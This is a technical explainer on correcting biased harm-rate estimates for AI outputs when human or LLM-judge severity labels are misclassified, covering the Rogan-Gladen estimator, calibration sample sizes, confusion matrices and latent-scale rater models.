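# Estimating true harm rates of AI outputs from misclassified severity labels

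## What is a harm rate, and why is a count of labels a biased estimate of it?

A harm rate is the share of an AI system's outputs that are harmful in some specified way. Developers publish such rates when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare systems. Nobody can study millions of outputs closely, so a person or a language model labels each output and someone counts the labels. Some labels are wrong, and the errors do not cancel out as the count grows. When harm is rare, these errors can make it look several times as common as it is.

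Statisticians have studied this problem in medical tests and surveys since the 1950s. In 1954 Bross described a mental health survey too large for psychiatrists to diagnose every respondent. The researchers would instead classify people using a cut-off on a questionnaire, and would misclassify some in each direction. The arithmetic is the same when a grading prompt is used to classify chatbot responses.

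### Which outputs, which unit, which harm

A harm rate depends on which outputs it covers, and that choice alone can change it by a factor of hundreds. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model produced harassment at a rate of 21.0% on prompts chosen because they had drawn bad responses before, and 63.4 per 100,000 responses in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. The first figure comes from a stress test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic. "Ordinary traffic" needs a definition too, since Williams and colleagues left out business accounts and conversations with file attachments, among others. A rate can also describe either the model alone or the whole product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports rates for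 the model without the filters around it, so users should encounter less harm than those rates suggest.

A harm rate also depends on the unit being counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.07% of weekly users but 0.01% of messages. The user rate is higher because a user who sends many messages is counted if even one of them shows such signs. Similarly, if every output had an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, about 1% of ten-output conversations would contain at least one harmful output. The share would be lower if harmful outputs were concentrated in a few conversations.

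The last choice is the kind and level of harm. Many grading schemes use ordinal labels, which come from an ordered set such as none, mild, moderate and severe, with no fixed distance between the steps. A harm rate can refer to one category, or to that category and everything above it, and "severe" and "moderate or worse" will give very different numbers for the same system. Together, these choices define the true share, written π, which statisticians call prevalence.

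### Raters and their errors

A rater is any person or model that labels outputs. An LLM judge is a large language model that labels outputs by following a written grading prompt. Williams and colleagues produced the traffic figure above by using GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, to judge the final response in each conversation. They note that the graders behind their reported rates "may be imperfect". Such a figure is a raw rate, the share of outputs that a rater labels harmful before any correction.

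To measure a rater's mistakes, evaluators compare its labels with reference labels, which they treat as true and which usually come from people. Outputs with both kinds of label form a calibration sample. Reference labels also contain errors (clinicians who graded ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time), but it helps to assume at first that they are correct.

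Two numbers describe the accuracy of a rater that labels outputs as harmful or harmless. Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that the rater flags a truly harmful output, and specificity (Sp) is the probability that it passes a truly harmless one. Youden's J, defined as Se + Sp − 1, is zero for a rater that flags harmful and harmless outputs at the same rate and one for a perfect rater.

### From the true rate to the raw rate

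Flags come from two places. Harmful outputs make up a share π of the total, and the rater catches a fraction Se of them. Harmless outputs make up the remaining 1 − π, and the rater wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of those. The raw rate p is the sum:

p = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

Suppose 1% of 100,000 outputs are harmful and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful outputs and 1,980 (2%) of the 99,000 harmless ones. The total is 2,880 flags, a raw rate of 2.88%, which is nearly three times the true rate, and 69% of the flags are false. Most of the flags are false because there are 99 times as many harmless outputs as harmful ones, so even a small error rate on the harmless outputs produces many false flags. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy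 people than sick ones.

Here is the same judge at other harm rates.

| True harm rate | Raw rate | Share of flags that are false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.00% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 2.09% | 96% |
| 1% | 2.88% | 69% |
| 5% | 6.40% | 30% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% | 10% |
| 50% | 46.0% | 2% |

At the top of the table, a large proportional change in the true rate produces a much smaller proportional change in the raw rate. The formula rearranges to p = (1 − Sp) + J·π, so false flags set a floor, here 2%, and real harm adds to it with slope J, here 0.88. A developer who cut the true rate from 1% to 0.5% would see the raw rate fall only from 2.88% to 2.44%, and might reasonably conclude that the work had achieved little. The floor also matters for very low published rates. A grader that wrongly flagged about one harmless response in 1,600 for harassment would report about 63 cases per 100,000 responses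 even if none contained harassment.

At the bottom of the table, the bias changes direction because there is more harm to miss, and misses outnumber false flags. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the true rate at which this change happens as (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is one in six for this judge. In the paper's own example, "positive" means a correct answer, and a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the figure is above 75%. Whether an LLM judge exaggerates harm therefore depends on how much harm there is.

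A count of labels can be biased even when the judge is highly accurate, because accuracy depends on the sum of misses and false flags, while the bias depends on the difference between them. When the harm rate is 1%, the judge in the example labels 97.9% of outputs correctly, but its count is almost three times the true number. At a harm rate of one in six, its accuracy is lower, at 96.7%, but its count is exactly right on average. A rater that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate at a harm rate of 1%, but would estimate the harm rate as zero.

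Labeling more outputs narrows the confidence interval around the raw rate but does not remove the bias. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge on test sets of 1,000 responses, 10,000 times for each of 21 true accuracies. At all but a few of those accuracies, the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true value.

Real judges can be much worse than the one in the example. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) tested language models on classifying sentences, one at a time, as harmful or not. Sensitivity was often above 85–95%, so the models missed few harmful sentences. But they often flagged 60–70% of sentences when only 10–40% were harmful, and often fewer than 30% of the flags were correct. If 20% of sentences were harmful, a sensitivity of 90% and a raw rate of 65% would imply a specificity of only about 41%.

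The raw rate alone does not determine the harm rate. A raw rate of 2.88% fits a harm rate of 1% with the judge described above, a harm rate of 3.2% with a judge that catches 90% of harm and never flags a harmless output, or a harm rate of zero with a judge whose specificity is 97.12%. The harm rate is therefore not identifiable from these data, meaning that even unlimited labels of the same kind would not narrow it to a single value. Estimating it requires outside information about the judge's errors.

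### Four ordered categories

A rater can make more kinds of mistakes with severity labels, so two numbers are no longer enough to describe the rater. Instead, we use a misclassification matrix M, also called a confusion matrix. It has one row for each true category and one column for each assigned label. Each entry is the probability that the rater assigns that label to an item in that true category, so each row adds up to 100%. The invented rater below is never off by more than one severity level.

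| True category | True share | Labels none | Labels mild | Labels moderate | Labels severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 96% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Mild | 8% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| Moderate | 1.8% | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Severe | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| **Share of all labels** | | **87.2%** | **10.18%** | **2.26%** | **0.36%** |

The share of outputs labelled severe is the sum of each true share multiplied by its entry in the "severe" column. Repeating this for every column gives the bottom row. In matrix notation, the calculation is q = Mᵀπ, where π is now the list of true shares and q is the list of label shares. The two-category formula is the same calculation with a two-by-two matrix.

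The rater labels 10% of severe outputs moderate and 10% of moderate outputs severe. Severe outputs are 0.2% of all outputs, so the severe count loses 0.02% of all outputs to the moderate label. Moderate outputs are 1.8%, so the severe count gains 0.18%. It ends up 80% too high, and half of the outputs in it are really moderate. Errors of this kind distort the rarest category most because its neighbour is so much larger, nine times as large here. Mistakes between labels further apart could also inflate the count. For example, calling just 0.1% of harmless outputs severe would add another 0.09%. But most mistakes are likely to be between adjacent labels, because that is where borderline cases fall.

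Collapsing the scale to "severe" and "not severe" avoids the matrix, since sensitivity and specificity are then enough. This works for a fixed mix of outputs, but the specificity depends on how many of the non-severe outputs are moderate. If moderate harm doubled to 3.6% and "none" fell by the same amount, the share of outputs labeled severe would rise from 0.36% to 0.54%, even though neither the rate of severe harm nor the rater had changed.

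### Labelling, ranking and estimating are different jobs

People ask raters to label individual outputs correctly, judge which of two systems is more harmful, and estimate how often harm occurs. These tasks are easy to confuse, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

Consider a judge with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 60%. At a harm rate of 1%, it flags about 40% of all outputs, and 98% of its flags are false. Its individual flags are too unreliable to justify blocking a response or suspending a user. But it still flags harmful outputs more often than harmless ones, so anyone who has measured its two error rates can solve the formula for π. The estimate is less precise because J is only 0.3. A rater with a J of zero can't be used this way, however accurate it looks, because its raw rate is the same at every harm rate.

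Raw rates can rank two systems correctly even when they are biased estimates of harm, provided the judge has the same error rates on both. *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, 1968) starts from a 1950s result that, if two groups have the same error rates, the apparent difference between them equals the true difference multiplied by J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. Under the first judge above, two systems with harm rates of 1% and 2% would show raw rates of 2.88% and 3.76%. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.88 percentage points and the ratio from 2 to 1.3, but the order stays the same as long as J is positive. Gullen and colleagues found "some comfort" in this, but pointed out that a smaller gap is harder to detect.

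Raw rates can rank systems in the wrong order when the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose the judge has a specificity of 98% on the first system and 99.5% on the second, perhaps because the first system discusses dangerous topics at length while refusing to help. The raw rates are then 2.88% and 2.29%, so the second system looks safer even though its true harm rate is twice as high. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this happens with real judges, in a test of whether answers to exam questions were correct. On mathematics questions, two models' true accuracies were 0.3 percentage points apart, but the raw labels from the judge Mistral Large put the less accurate model ahead by 4.6 points. On biology questions, the same judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's.

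Gullen and colleagues left classification into "absent, mild, moderate, or severe" for later work and guessed that the comforting features would carry over, but they may not hold for the severe category. Suppose the four-category rater above labels outputs from two systems, with the same matrix for both. The first system has 1.8% moderate and 0.2% severe outputs, and the rater labels 0.36% of its outputs severe. The second has 3.6% moderate and 0.1% severe outputs, and the rater labels 0.45% severe. The second system therefore has a lower rate of severe outputs but a higher rate of severe labels, even though the rater treats both systems the same way.

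### When an output has more than one label

Everything so far used one label per output. Evaluators often collect several from different people or models, and then it matters whether the raters make mistakes independently. Conditional independence is the assumption that once an output's true category is known, knowing one of its labels doesn't help predict another.

Two smoke alarms in a house illustrate the independence assumption. A fire sets off both, so they tend to ring together, and the assumption allows for that. It concerns what happens when there is no fire. If the alarms are in different rooms and each has its own occasional fault, a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. If both hang above the same toaster, burnt toast sets off both, so the second alarm adds no evidence of a fire. Similarly, two judges that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless outputs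 will both flag the same harmless output 0.04% of the time if their errors are independent, and up to 2% of the time if they make the same mistakes.

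## How does a sample of checked labels correct the count?

Evaluators use a calibration sample to estimate the judge's Se and Sp. They can then solve the raw-rate formula for the true harm rate.

The raw rate is a floor of false flags plus real harm multiplied by J, or p = (1 − Sp) + J·π. Subtracting the floor and dividing by J gives the harm rate:

π = (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

The judge in the earlier example flagged 2.88% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Subtracting the 2% false-positive rate leaves 0.88 percentage points, and dividing that by 0.88 (the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate) gives the true rate of 1%.

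Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, derived this correction for medicine, where people were using the share of positive tests to estimate how common a disease was. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator, and machine-learning researchers call it the adjusted count. The formula is undefined when J is zero, because it divides by J. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that the formula still works when J is negative, because a test that comes up positive more often for healthy people than for sick ones still carries information.

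### How many checked labels does a low rate need?

The correction is only as good as the estimates of Se and Sp. Its approximate variance, the square of its standard error, is

Var(π) ≈ [Var(p) + (1 − π)²·Var(Sp) + π²·Var(Se)]/J²

Each variance inside the brackets is the variance of a simple proportion. For Sp, this is Sp(1 − Sp) divided by the number of harmless outputs in the calibration sample. When harm is rare, (1 − π)² is close to one and π² is close to zero, so errors in the estimated specificity affect the result almost in full, while errors in the estimated sensitivity have little effect.

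Suppose the judge labels 100,000 outputs and the calibration sample has 200 harmful and 200 harmless ones. Chance variation in the raw rate contributes a standard error of 0.06 percentage points, and the uncertainty in Se contributes 0.02. The uncertainty in Sp contributes 1.1 points, which is more than the harm rate. Labeling another million outputs with the judge would not reduce the uncertainty from Sp.

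| Harmless outputs checked | Standard error from Sp alone | Relative to a 1% harm rate | Relative to a 0.1% harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1.1 points | 1.1 times | 11 times |
| 1,000 | 0.50 points | 0.50 times | 5.0 times |
| 5,000 | 0.22 points | 0.22 times | 2.2 times |
| 20,000 | 0.11 points | 0.11 times | 1.1 times |

If evaluators want a standard error no larger than a quarter of the harm rate, they need about 4,000 checked harmless outputs with this judge at a harm rate of 1%, and about 400,000 at a rate of 0.1%. With a better judge, whose specificity is 99.95%, about 10,000 would be enough at a rate of 0.1%.

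Medical studies have the same problem. Edwards and colleagues examined a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, a raw rate of 5.3%. The study that had checked the test included only 32 women without HIV, one of whom tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate would have been about 5.7% if that woman had tested negative, and below zero if one more of the 32 had tested positive.

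Comparing two systems takes far fewer checked labels than estimating the harm rate of one. Any error in the estimated specificity shifts both corrected rates by nearly the same amount, so it almost cancels in the difference between them. That difference equals the difference between the raw rates, divided by J. With 200 checked outputs of each kind and 100,000 judged outputs per system, the estimated difference between harm rates of 1% and 2% would have a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. This works only if the judge has the same error rates on both systems.

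### Intervals and the choice of outputs to check

The confidence interval for the corrected rate should allow for the uncertainty in the estimates of Se and Sp. In the example with 200 harmless outputs, treating these estimates as exact would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.88% to 1.12%, which is far too narrow. Hársfalvi (2025), in *Handling misclassification in statistical analysis*, credits Lang and Reiczigel with pointing out this problem in 2014 and proposing an interval that allows for uncertainty in both the count and the estimates of Se and Sp.

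Lee and colleagues applied that interval to LLM judges. It uses the variance formula above with small adjustments, such as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each half of the calibration sample. The adjustments matter when a judge makes no mistakes on a small sample, because the plain formula would estimate its specificity as exactly 100%. If the judge's error rates on the 200 harmless and 200 harmful outputs exactly matched its true error rates, the interval would run from 0% to 2.8%. With 20,000 harmless outputs instead of 200, it would run from 0.75% to 1.26%.

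Lee and colleagues tested the corrected interval in the simulations where the raw rate's interval had almost always missed the true accuracy. The judge had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and each run had 200 calibration responses. At all 21 true accuracies, the corrected interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time. They also used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. For six chatbots, the intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Intervals that wide may be tolerable for a win rate near 50%, but they would be useless for a harm rate of 1%.

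*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) reports a broader test on about a million simulated data sets. Four older kinds of interval contained the true prevalence much less than 95% of the time. The Lang-Reiczigel interval and a Bayesian interval contained it close to 95% of the time.

Evaluators can also narrow the interval by choosing which outputs to check. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot, for example ten harmful and ten harmless outputs, to get rough error rates. With the rest of the budget, evaluators check about (1/p − 1)·√κ harmless outputs for each harmful one, where κ is the judge's error rate on harmless outputs divided by its error rate on harmful ones. For the example judge, κ is 0.2 and the ratio is about 15 to 1. With a budget of 200 labels, evaluators would check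 188 harmless and 12 harmful outputs, and the standard error from calibration would be 1.15 points, compared with 1.6 for an even split.

The rule substitutes the raw rate for the true rate, which is a poor approximation when most flags are false. Minimizing the variance formula directly gives a ratio of about 46 to 1 here. But the difference matters little, because that ratio would only lower the standard error to 1.14 points, and 200 labels are too few under any split.

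### Negative estimates

The corrected rate is negative whenever the judge flags a smaller share of the target outputs than of the harmless calibration outputs. This happens often at low harm rates. In the example, 200 harmless outputs should produce four false flags on average. The corrected rate is 2.1% if they produce two and −0.1% if they produce six. About one calibration sample in five will produce six or more by chance alone.

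The usual response to a negative estimate is to report zero. This brings the estimate closer to the true rate, but it reduces only the errors on the low side, so the estimates become too high on average. Over many calibration samples of 200 harmless outputs, the truncated estimate would average about 1.13% when the true rate is 1%, and about 0.4% when the system produces no harm. Anyone averaging or comparing results across many systems should therefore keep the negative values, and any reported zero should come with an interval.

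A Bayesian estimate avoids the problem by starting from a probability distribution over rates between 0% and 100% and updating it with the data. Flor and colleagues found that when the Rogan-Gladen estimate was negative, the Bayesian errors were roughly symmetric around zero. However, they drew the true prevalences evenly from 0% to 100%, the same distribution their Bayesian method started from. This favored the Bayesian method, and it gives little evidence of how the method performs at harm rates below 1%, where the starting distribution would have more influence on the estimate.

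An estimate far below zero, relative to its standard error, suggests that the judge's error rates in the calibration sample do not apply to the target outputs. Flor and colleagues advise against correcting in such cases until someone has worked out what is wrong with the accuracy figures. In their example, an Australian study of a stomach infection, correcting for the test's published error rates would have produced negative prevalences in two age groups.

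### When the correction makes things worse

The correction removes bias but adds noise, which can cause more error than the bias did. Mean squared error, the squared bias plus the variance, accounts for both. The raw rate in the example is 1.88 points too high. By the variance formula, the corrected rate has a larger typical error than that if the calibration sample has fewer than about 70 harmless outputs. With a sample that small, the raw rate would be more accurate on average, though still biased upward.

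Kloos, Meertens and colleagues (2021) show the same thing in *Comparing Correction Methods to Reduce Misclassification Bias*, a study for official statistics. They considered a poor classifier, with accuracies of 60% and 70% on two equally common classes, and 1,000 checked items. The root mean squared error was 5.000 percentage points for the raw count and 5.003 for the corrected one. The correction didn't reduce the error, even with a fairly large sample, because J was only 0.3.

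The second case is closer to rare harm because one class made up only 2% of items. The classifier correctly labeled 94% of that class and 97% of the other. The correction cut the error from 2.8 points to 0.60, but counting only the 1,000 checked items, without using the classifier, gave a smaller error of 0.44 points.

Using checked labels to calibrate an LLM judge can give a less precise harm rate than using those labels alone. Suppose people check 20,000 randomly chosen outputs and find that 200 are harmful. From these labels alone, they can estimate a harm rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. If they use the same labels to calibrate the example judge, the standard error is at least 0.11 points, no matter how many outputs the judge labels. For a judge with a sensitivity of 90%, the corrected estimate is more precise than the estimate from checked labels alone only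 if the false-flag rate is below roughly 0.7 times the harm rate.

Lee and colleagues worked out the general case of this comparison. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can beat human labels at any true rate. Just above that threshold, it does so only when the true rate is near 50%. By their formula, both would have to be about 99% to match human labels at a true rate of 1%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough at any true rate, although the stronger ones came closer. On AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough over some range of true rates.

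The noise can also disturb rankings. Lee and colleagues ranked the six chatbots 100 times, using a different random tenth of the data for calibration each time. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the raw rates never gave the correct order, while the corrected rates gave it 37% of the time. With GPT-4.1, a better judge on this task, the raw rates gave the correct order 86% of the time and the corrected rates only 46%. When calibration used 40% of the data, the corrected rates were right more often than the raw rates, 75% of the time compared with 61%.

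The main reason to use the correction at low harm rates is that evaluators can reuse the calibration sample. A count of checked labels describes only the outputs that people checked, so evaluators need a new sample for every new model. If the judge's error rates carry over from one model to the next, 20,000 checked outputs could serve many evaluations.

### More than two categories

With severity labels, the misclassification matrix M replaces Se and Sp. The label shares are q = Mᵀπ, so the true shares are π = (Mᵀ)⁻¹q. Evaluators estimate each row of M from the calibration outputs in the corresponding true category, then invert Mᵀ.

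Here is a small case with 10,000 outputs and three categories.

| True category | True number | Labels none | Labels moderate | Labels severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9,000 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Moderate | 900 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Severe | 100 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| **All labels** | | **8,910** | **920** | **170** |

An evaluator sees the bottom row and estimates the percentages, but doesn't know the true numbers. Call them x, y and z, from none to severe. Each column gives one equation:

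0.98x + 0.10y = 8,910

0.02x + 0.80y + 0.20z = 920

0.10y + 0.80z = 170

The first equation gives x = 9,091.8 − 0.102y, and the third gives z = 212.5 − 0.125y. Substituting both into the second gives y = 900, so x = 9,000 and z = 100. The raw count of 170 severe labels was 70% higher than the true count of 100, which the correction recovers exactly.

The correction recovers the true count only because the matrix is exactly right. A random calibration sample of 1,000 outputs would contain about 900 harmless, 90 moderate and 10 severe ones. On average, the rater would label 9 of the 90 moderate outputs severe. If the rater labeled 13 of them severe and correspondingly fewer moderate, the estimated number of severe outputs would fall from 100 to 37. If the rater labeled only 5 of them severe, the estimate would rise to 154. In roughly one sample in five, chance alone would move the number labeled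 severe at least 4 away from the average of 9.

Errors in the other rows also affect the estimate. If the rater labeled 6 of the 10 severe calibration outputs severe instead of the expected 8, the estimate would be 141. If it labeled one of the 900 harmless outputs severe, the estimate would drop to 87, because that one label represents about ten outputs in the full set. An estimate of a rare category is unstable because there are few examples for estimating its own row and because small errors in the rows of much larger categories can distort it badly. If severe harm were ten times rarer, more than a third of calibration samples of this size would contain no severe outputs, so they couldn't be used to estimate the severe row.

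Lee and colleagues simulated a six-category version, modeled on conference reviewers' scores, with 1,000 papers and 200 calibration items. The simulated judge gave too many scores in the middle of the scale. It labeled an average of 312 papers "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced this to 265. The correction was less helpful for the rare scores at the ends. There were 50 true "strong accepts", but the raw count averaged 43 and the corrected count 57. The corrected count also varied over three times as much from run to run, so the raw count was the better estimate for this category.

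Evaluators have two remedies when the labels are ordered. The first is a banded matrix, which assumes that the rater is never off by more than one level and sets all the other entries to zero. On a four-level scale, this cuts the number of error rates to estimate from twelve to six. It would also have prevented the single stray label above from changing the result. But the assumption can be wrong. If the rater actually labels one in 900 harmless outputs severe, the estimate would be about 113 severe outputs when the true number is 100. If only 10 outputs were severe, the estimate would be more than double the true number.

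The second remedy is to merge rare categories with their neighbors. If moderate and severe are combined, the two-category formula applies again. With a sensitivity of 91%, a specificity of 98% and a raw rate of 10.9%, it gives the correct rate of 10%. The estimate is much more stable because the sensitivity is now based on about 100 calibration outputs. But the developer can no longer tell how much of the harm is severe, which may be what they most needed to know.

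Evaluators could also keep the severe category and deliberately collect more severe examples, perhaps from stress tests. Each row of M describes one true category, so the calibration sample does not need the same mix of categories as the target. But severe outputs from stress tests may be easier or harder to recognize than those in ordinary use.

### The assumption behind the correction

All of these methods assume that the judge has the same error rates on the calibration sample as on the target population, but the harm rates in the two can differ. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of such a difference by fixing the test set's true accuracy at 50% and varying the calibration set's from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout. Other methods became biased, including prediction-powered inference, which adjusts the raw rate by the judge's average error in the calibration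 sample. The method that performed best for Kloos and colleagues also became biased, because it uses the share of flagged items that are truly positive, which changes with the harm rate.

A small difference in error rates between the calibration sample and the target outputs can make the corrected harm rate badly wrong. Suppose the example judge has a specificity of 98% on the calibration sample but 97.5% on the target outputs. The raw rate becomes 3.4%, and the corrected harm rate is 1.6% instead of the true 1%. With 20,000 harmless calibration outputs, the 95% interval would run from about 1.3% to 1.8%, which excludes the true rate. More calibration labels from the same source would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Differences between real populations can be far larger than half a percentage point, as they were for the judge in Fiedler's biology test.

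## How does a latent severity scale explain and correct misclassified labels?

A misclassification matrix has separate error rates for each severity label, so evaluators have to estimate the rates for the rarest label from a handful of examples. A latent-scale model represents the labels as bands on one continuous severity scale, so a few parameters determine every error rate. Evaluators can estimate most of these parameters from the common labels.

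### From severity to labels

Each output has a latent severity T, which nobody observes directly. A rater perceives T plus some random noise e and compares the result with a set of thresholds. If T + e is above the severe threshold, the label is "severe". If it falls between the moderate and severe thresholds, the label is "moderate", and so on.

Suppose T has a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An output is truly mild or worse if T is above 1.28 (10% of outputs), moderate or worse if T is above 2.33 (1%), and severe if T is above 3.09 (0.1%). The rater uses the same thresholds. The noise is normal with standard deviation 0.5 and mean 0, so the rater doesn't tend to exaggerate or play down harm.

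Because T and e are independent, their variances add, so T + e has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.118. The severe threshold is therefore only 3.09/1.118 = 2.76 standard deviations above the average perception, and a normal variable exceeds that point 0.29% of the time.

| Level | Threshold | True share at or above | Threshold ÷ 1.118 | Labeled share at or above | Labeled ÷ true |
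| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 1.28 | 10% | 1.15 | 12.6% | 1.3 |
| Moderate | 2.33 | 1% | 2.08 | 1.87% | 1.9 |
| Severe | 3.09 | 0.1% | 2.76 | 0.29% | 2.9 |

The noise raises perceived severity as often as it lowers it, but it still inflates every share because more outputs lie just below each threshold than just above it. Outputs are 3.6 times as common half a unit below the mild threshold as half a unit above it. At the severe threshold, the same ratio is 22. The noise moves 0.22% of all outputs above the severe threshold and 0.03% below it, so the severe share rises by almost twice its true value.

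The three thresholds and the size of the noise also determine the whole misclassification matrix.

| True category | Labels none | Labels mild | Labels moderate | Labels severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.5% | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Mild | 26.0% | 61.9% | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 0.7% | 30.9% | 50.9% | 17.5% |
| Severe | 0.0% | 2.8% | 28.8% | 68.4% |

Most errors are off by one level because an error of two levels takes much more noise. Moderate outputs have the highest error rate, since their band is narrow and noise can push them out of it in either direction. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Simulation-free extrapolation for misspecified models induced by categorizing an error-prone continuous covariate*, found a similar pattern in dietary data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They divided people into fifths by fat intake, which a one-day food diary measures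 with a lot of noise. They estimated that about 37% of people in the top and bottom fifths were misclassified, compared with over 70% in the middle three.

Only 24% of this rater's severe labels are on severe outputs. Another 55% are on moderate outputs and 21% on mild ones.

The model also shows how large the error from correcting with checked labels can be when the mix of outputs changes. Suppose a new system's outputs are half a unit more severe on average, but the rater has not changed. More of the non-severe outputs now lie close to the severe threshold, so the rater's false positive rate rises from 0.2% to 0.7%. The true severe rate is 0.48%, but correcting with the old sensitivity and specificity would give 1.2%. If the new system's outputs were half a unit less severe instead, the corrected rate would be negative. A latent-scale model avoids both errors because it keeps the old thresholds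 and noise but estimates the new system's average severity afresh.

### Measuring the noise with a second rater

Suppose a second rater labels the same outputs with the same thresholds and independent noise, also with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two perceptions have only T in common, so their covariance is the variance of T, which is 1. Each perception has a variance of 1.25, so their correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.80.

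We can't observe the raters' perceptions, but we can estimate their correlation from the labels. In this example, both raters label the same output mild or worse 7.4% of the time. The figure would be 1.6% if their perceptions were unrelated and 12.6% if they were identical. If the perceptions follow a joint normal distribution, only a correlation of 0.80 produces 7.4%.

Statisticians call this estimate the polychoric correlation. Karl Pearson introduced the version for two categories in 1901. *Robust Estimation of Polychoric Correlation* (Welz, Mair and Alfons, 2024) describes the usual calculation, which follows a 1979 paper by Olsson. Analysts cross-tabulate the two sets of labels, then find the thresholds and correlation that make the observed table most probable. In a quicker version, they first set each threshold so that a standard normal variable exceeds it as often as labels fall in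 the categories above it, then search only for the correlation.

The analyst can now run the example backwards:

- The rater labels 0.29% of outputs severe, so the severe threshold is 2.76 standard deviations above the average perception.
- A correlation of 0.80 implies a noise variance of 1/0.80 − 1 = 0.25, so perceptions have a standard deviation of 1.118 on the scale of T.
- The threshold is therefore at 2.76 × 1.118 = 3.09 on that scale, and T exceeds 3.09 for 0.1% of outputs.

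The same steps correct 12.6% to 10% and 1.87% to 1%. The analyst can measure the noise without reference labels, mostly from the many mild labels. The estimated severe rate is moderately sensitive to the correlation. It would be 0.07% with an estimated correlation of 0.75 and 0.14% with 0.85.

If the two raters might differ in how noisy they are, the analyst cannot estimate each rater's noise from their correlation alone and needs a third rater. Noise that raters share is a bigger problem, because it raises their correlation without making either more accurate, which makes the correction too small.

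### Three versions of the model

The model in the example is an ordered probit with measurement error. It gives the probability that rater j assigns label k or higher to output i:

P(label ≥ k) = Φ((Tᵢ − cⱼₖ)/σⱼ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, cⱼₖ is the rater's threshold for label k, and σⱼ is the standard deviation of the rater's noise. In *Bayesian models for missing and misclassified variables using integrated nested Laplace approximations*, Skarstein, Bastos and colleagues (2024) treat misclassified variables in regression the same way, as continuous quantities measured with error and then cut into categories. They caution that whether this is valid depends on the situation.

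Samejima published the graded response model in 1969 for scoring exams. It has the same structure but uses logistic noise, which has a simpler formula:

P(label ≥ k) = 1/(1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

The latent quantity θ corresponds to T, and βₖ is the threshold for label k. The discrimination α describes how sharply the rater separates outputs on either side of a threshold. The standard deviation of the noise is about 1.81/α, so a standard deviation of 0.5 corresponds to an α of 3.6. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, derive the formula for LLM judges and note that logistic and normal noise are nearly indistinguishable in practice. In the example, logistic noise with the same standard deviation would raise the share of severe labels only from 0.29% to 0.31%.

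The many-facet Rasch model is useful when many raters each answer several questions about an output. It compares neighboring labels:

log(Pₖ/Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − αⱼ − τₖ

The left side is the log odds that the rater picks label k over the one below it. The output's severity is θₙ. The difficulty δᵢ is high for a question on which few outputs score highly, and τₖ is the extra step needed to reach label k. Here αⱼ is the rater's strictness about what counts as harm, unlike the α in Samejima's model, and it shifts all of that rater's thresholds equally. If one rater's αⱼ is one unit higher than another's, that rater's odds of choosing the higher of two neighboring labels are 2.7 times lower.

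Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied this model to 50,070 social media comments. The 11,143 raters answered ten questions about each comment they saw, such as whether it insulted, dehumanized or called for violence. Each rater labeled 26 comments, including six from a reference set that many others also labeled. This overlap is necessary because a rater who is slow to call comments hateful could otherwise give hateful comments the same labels that a quicker rater gives milder ones.

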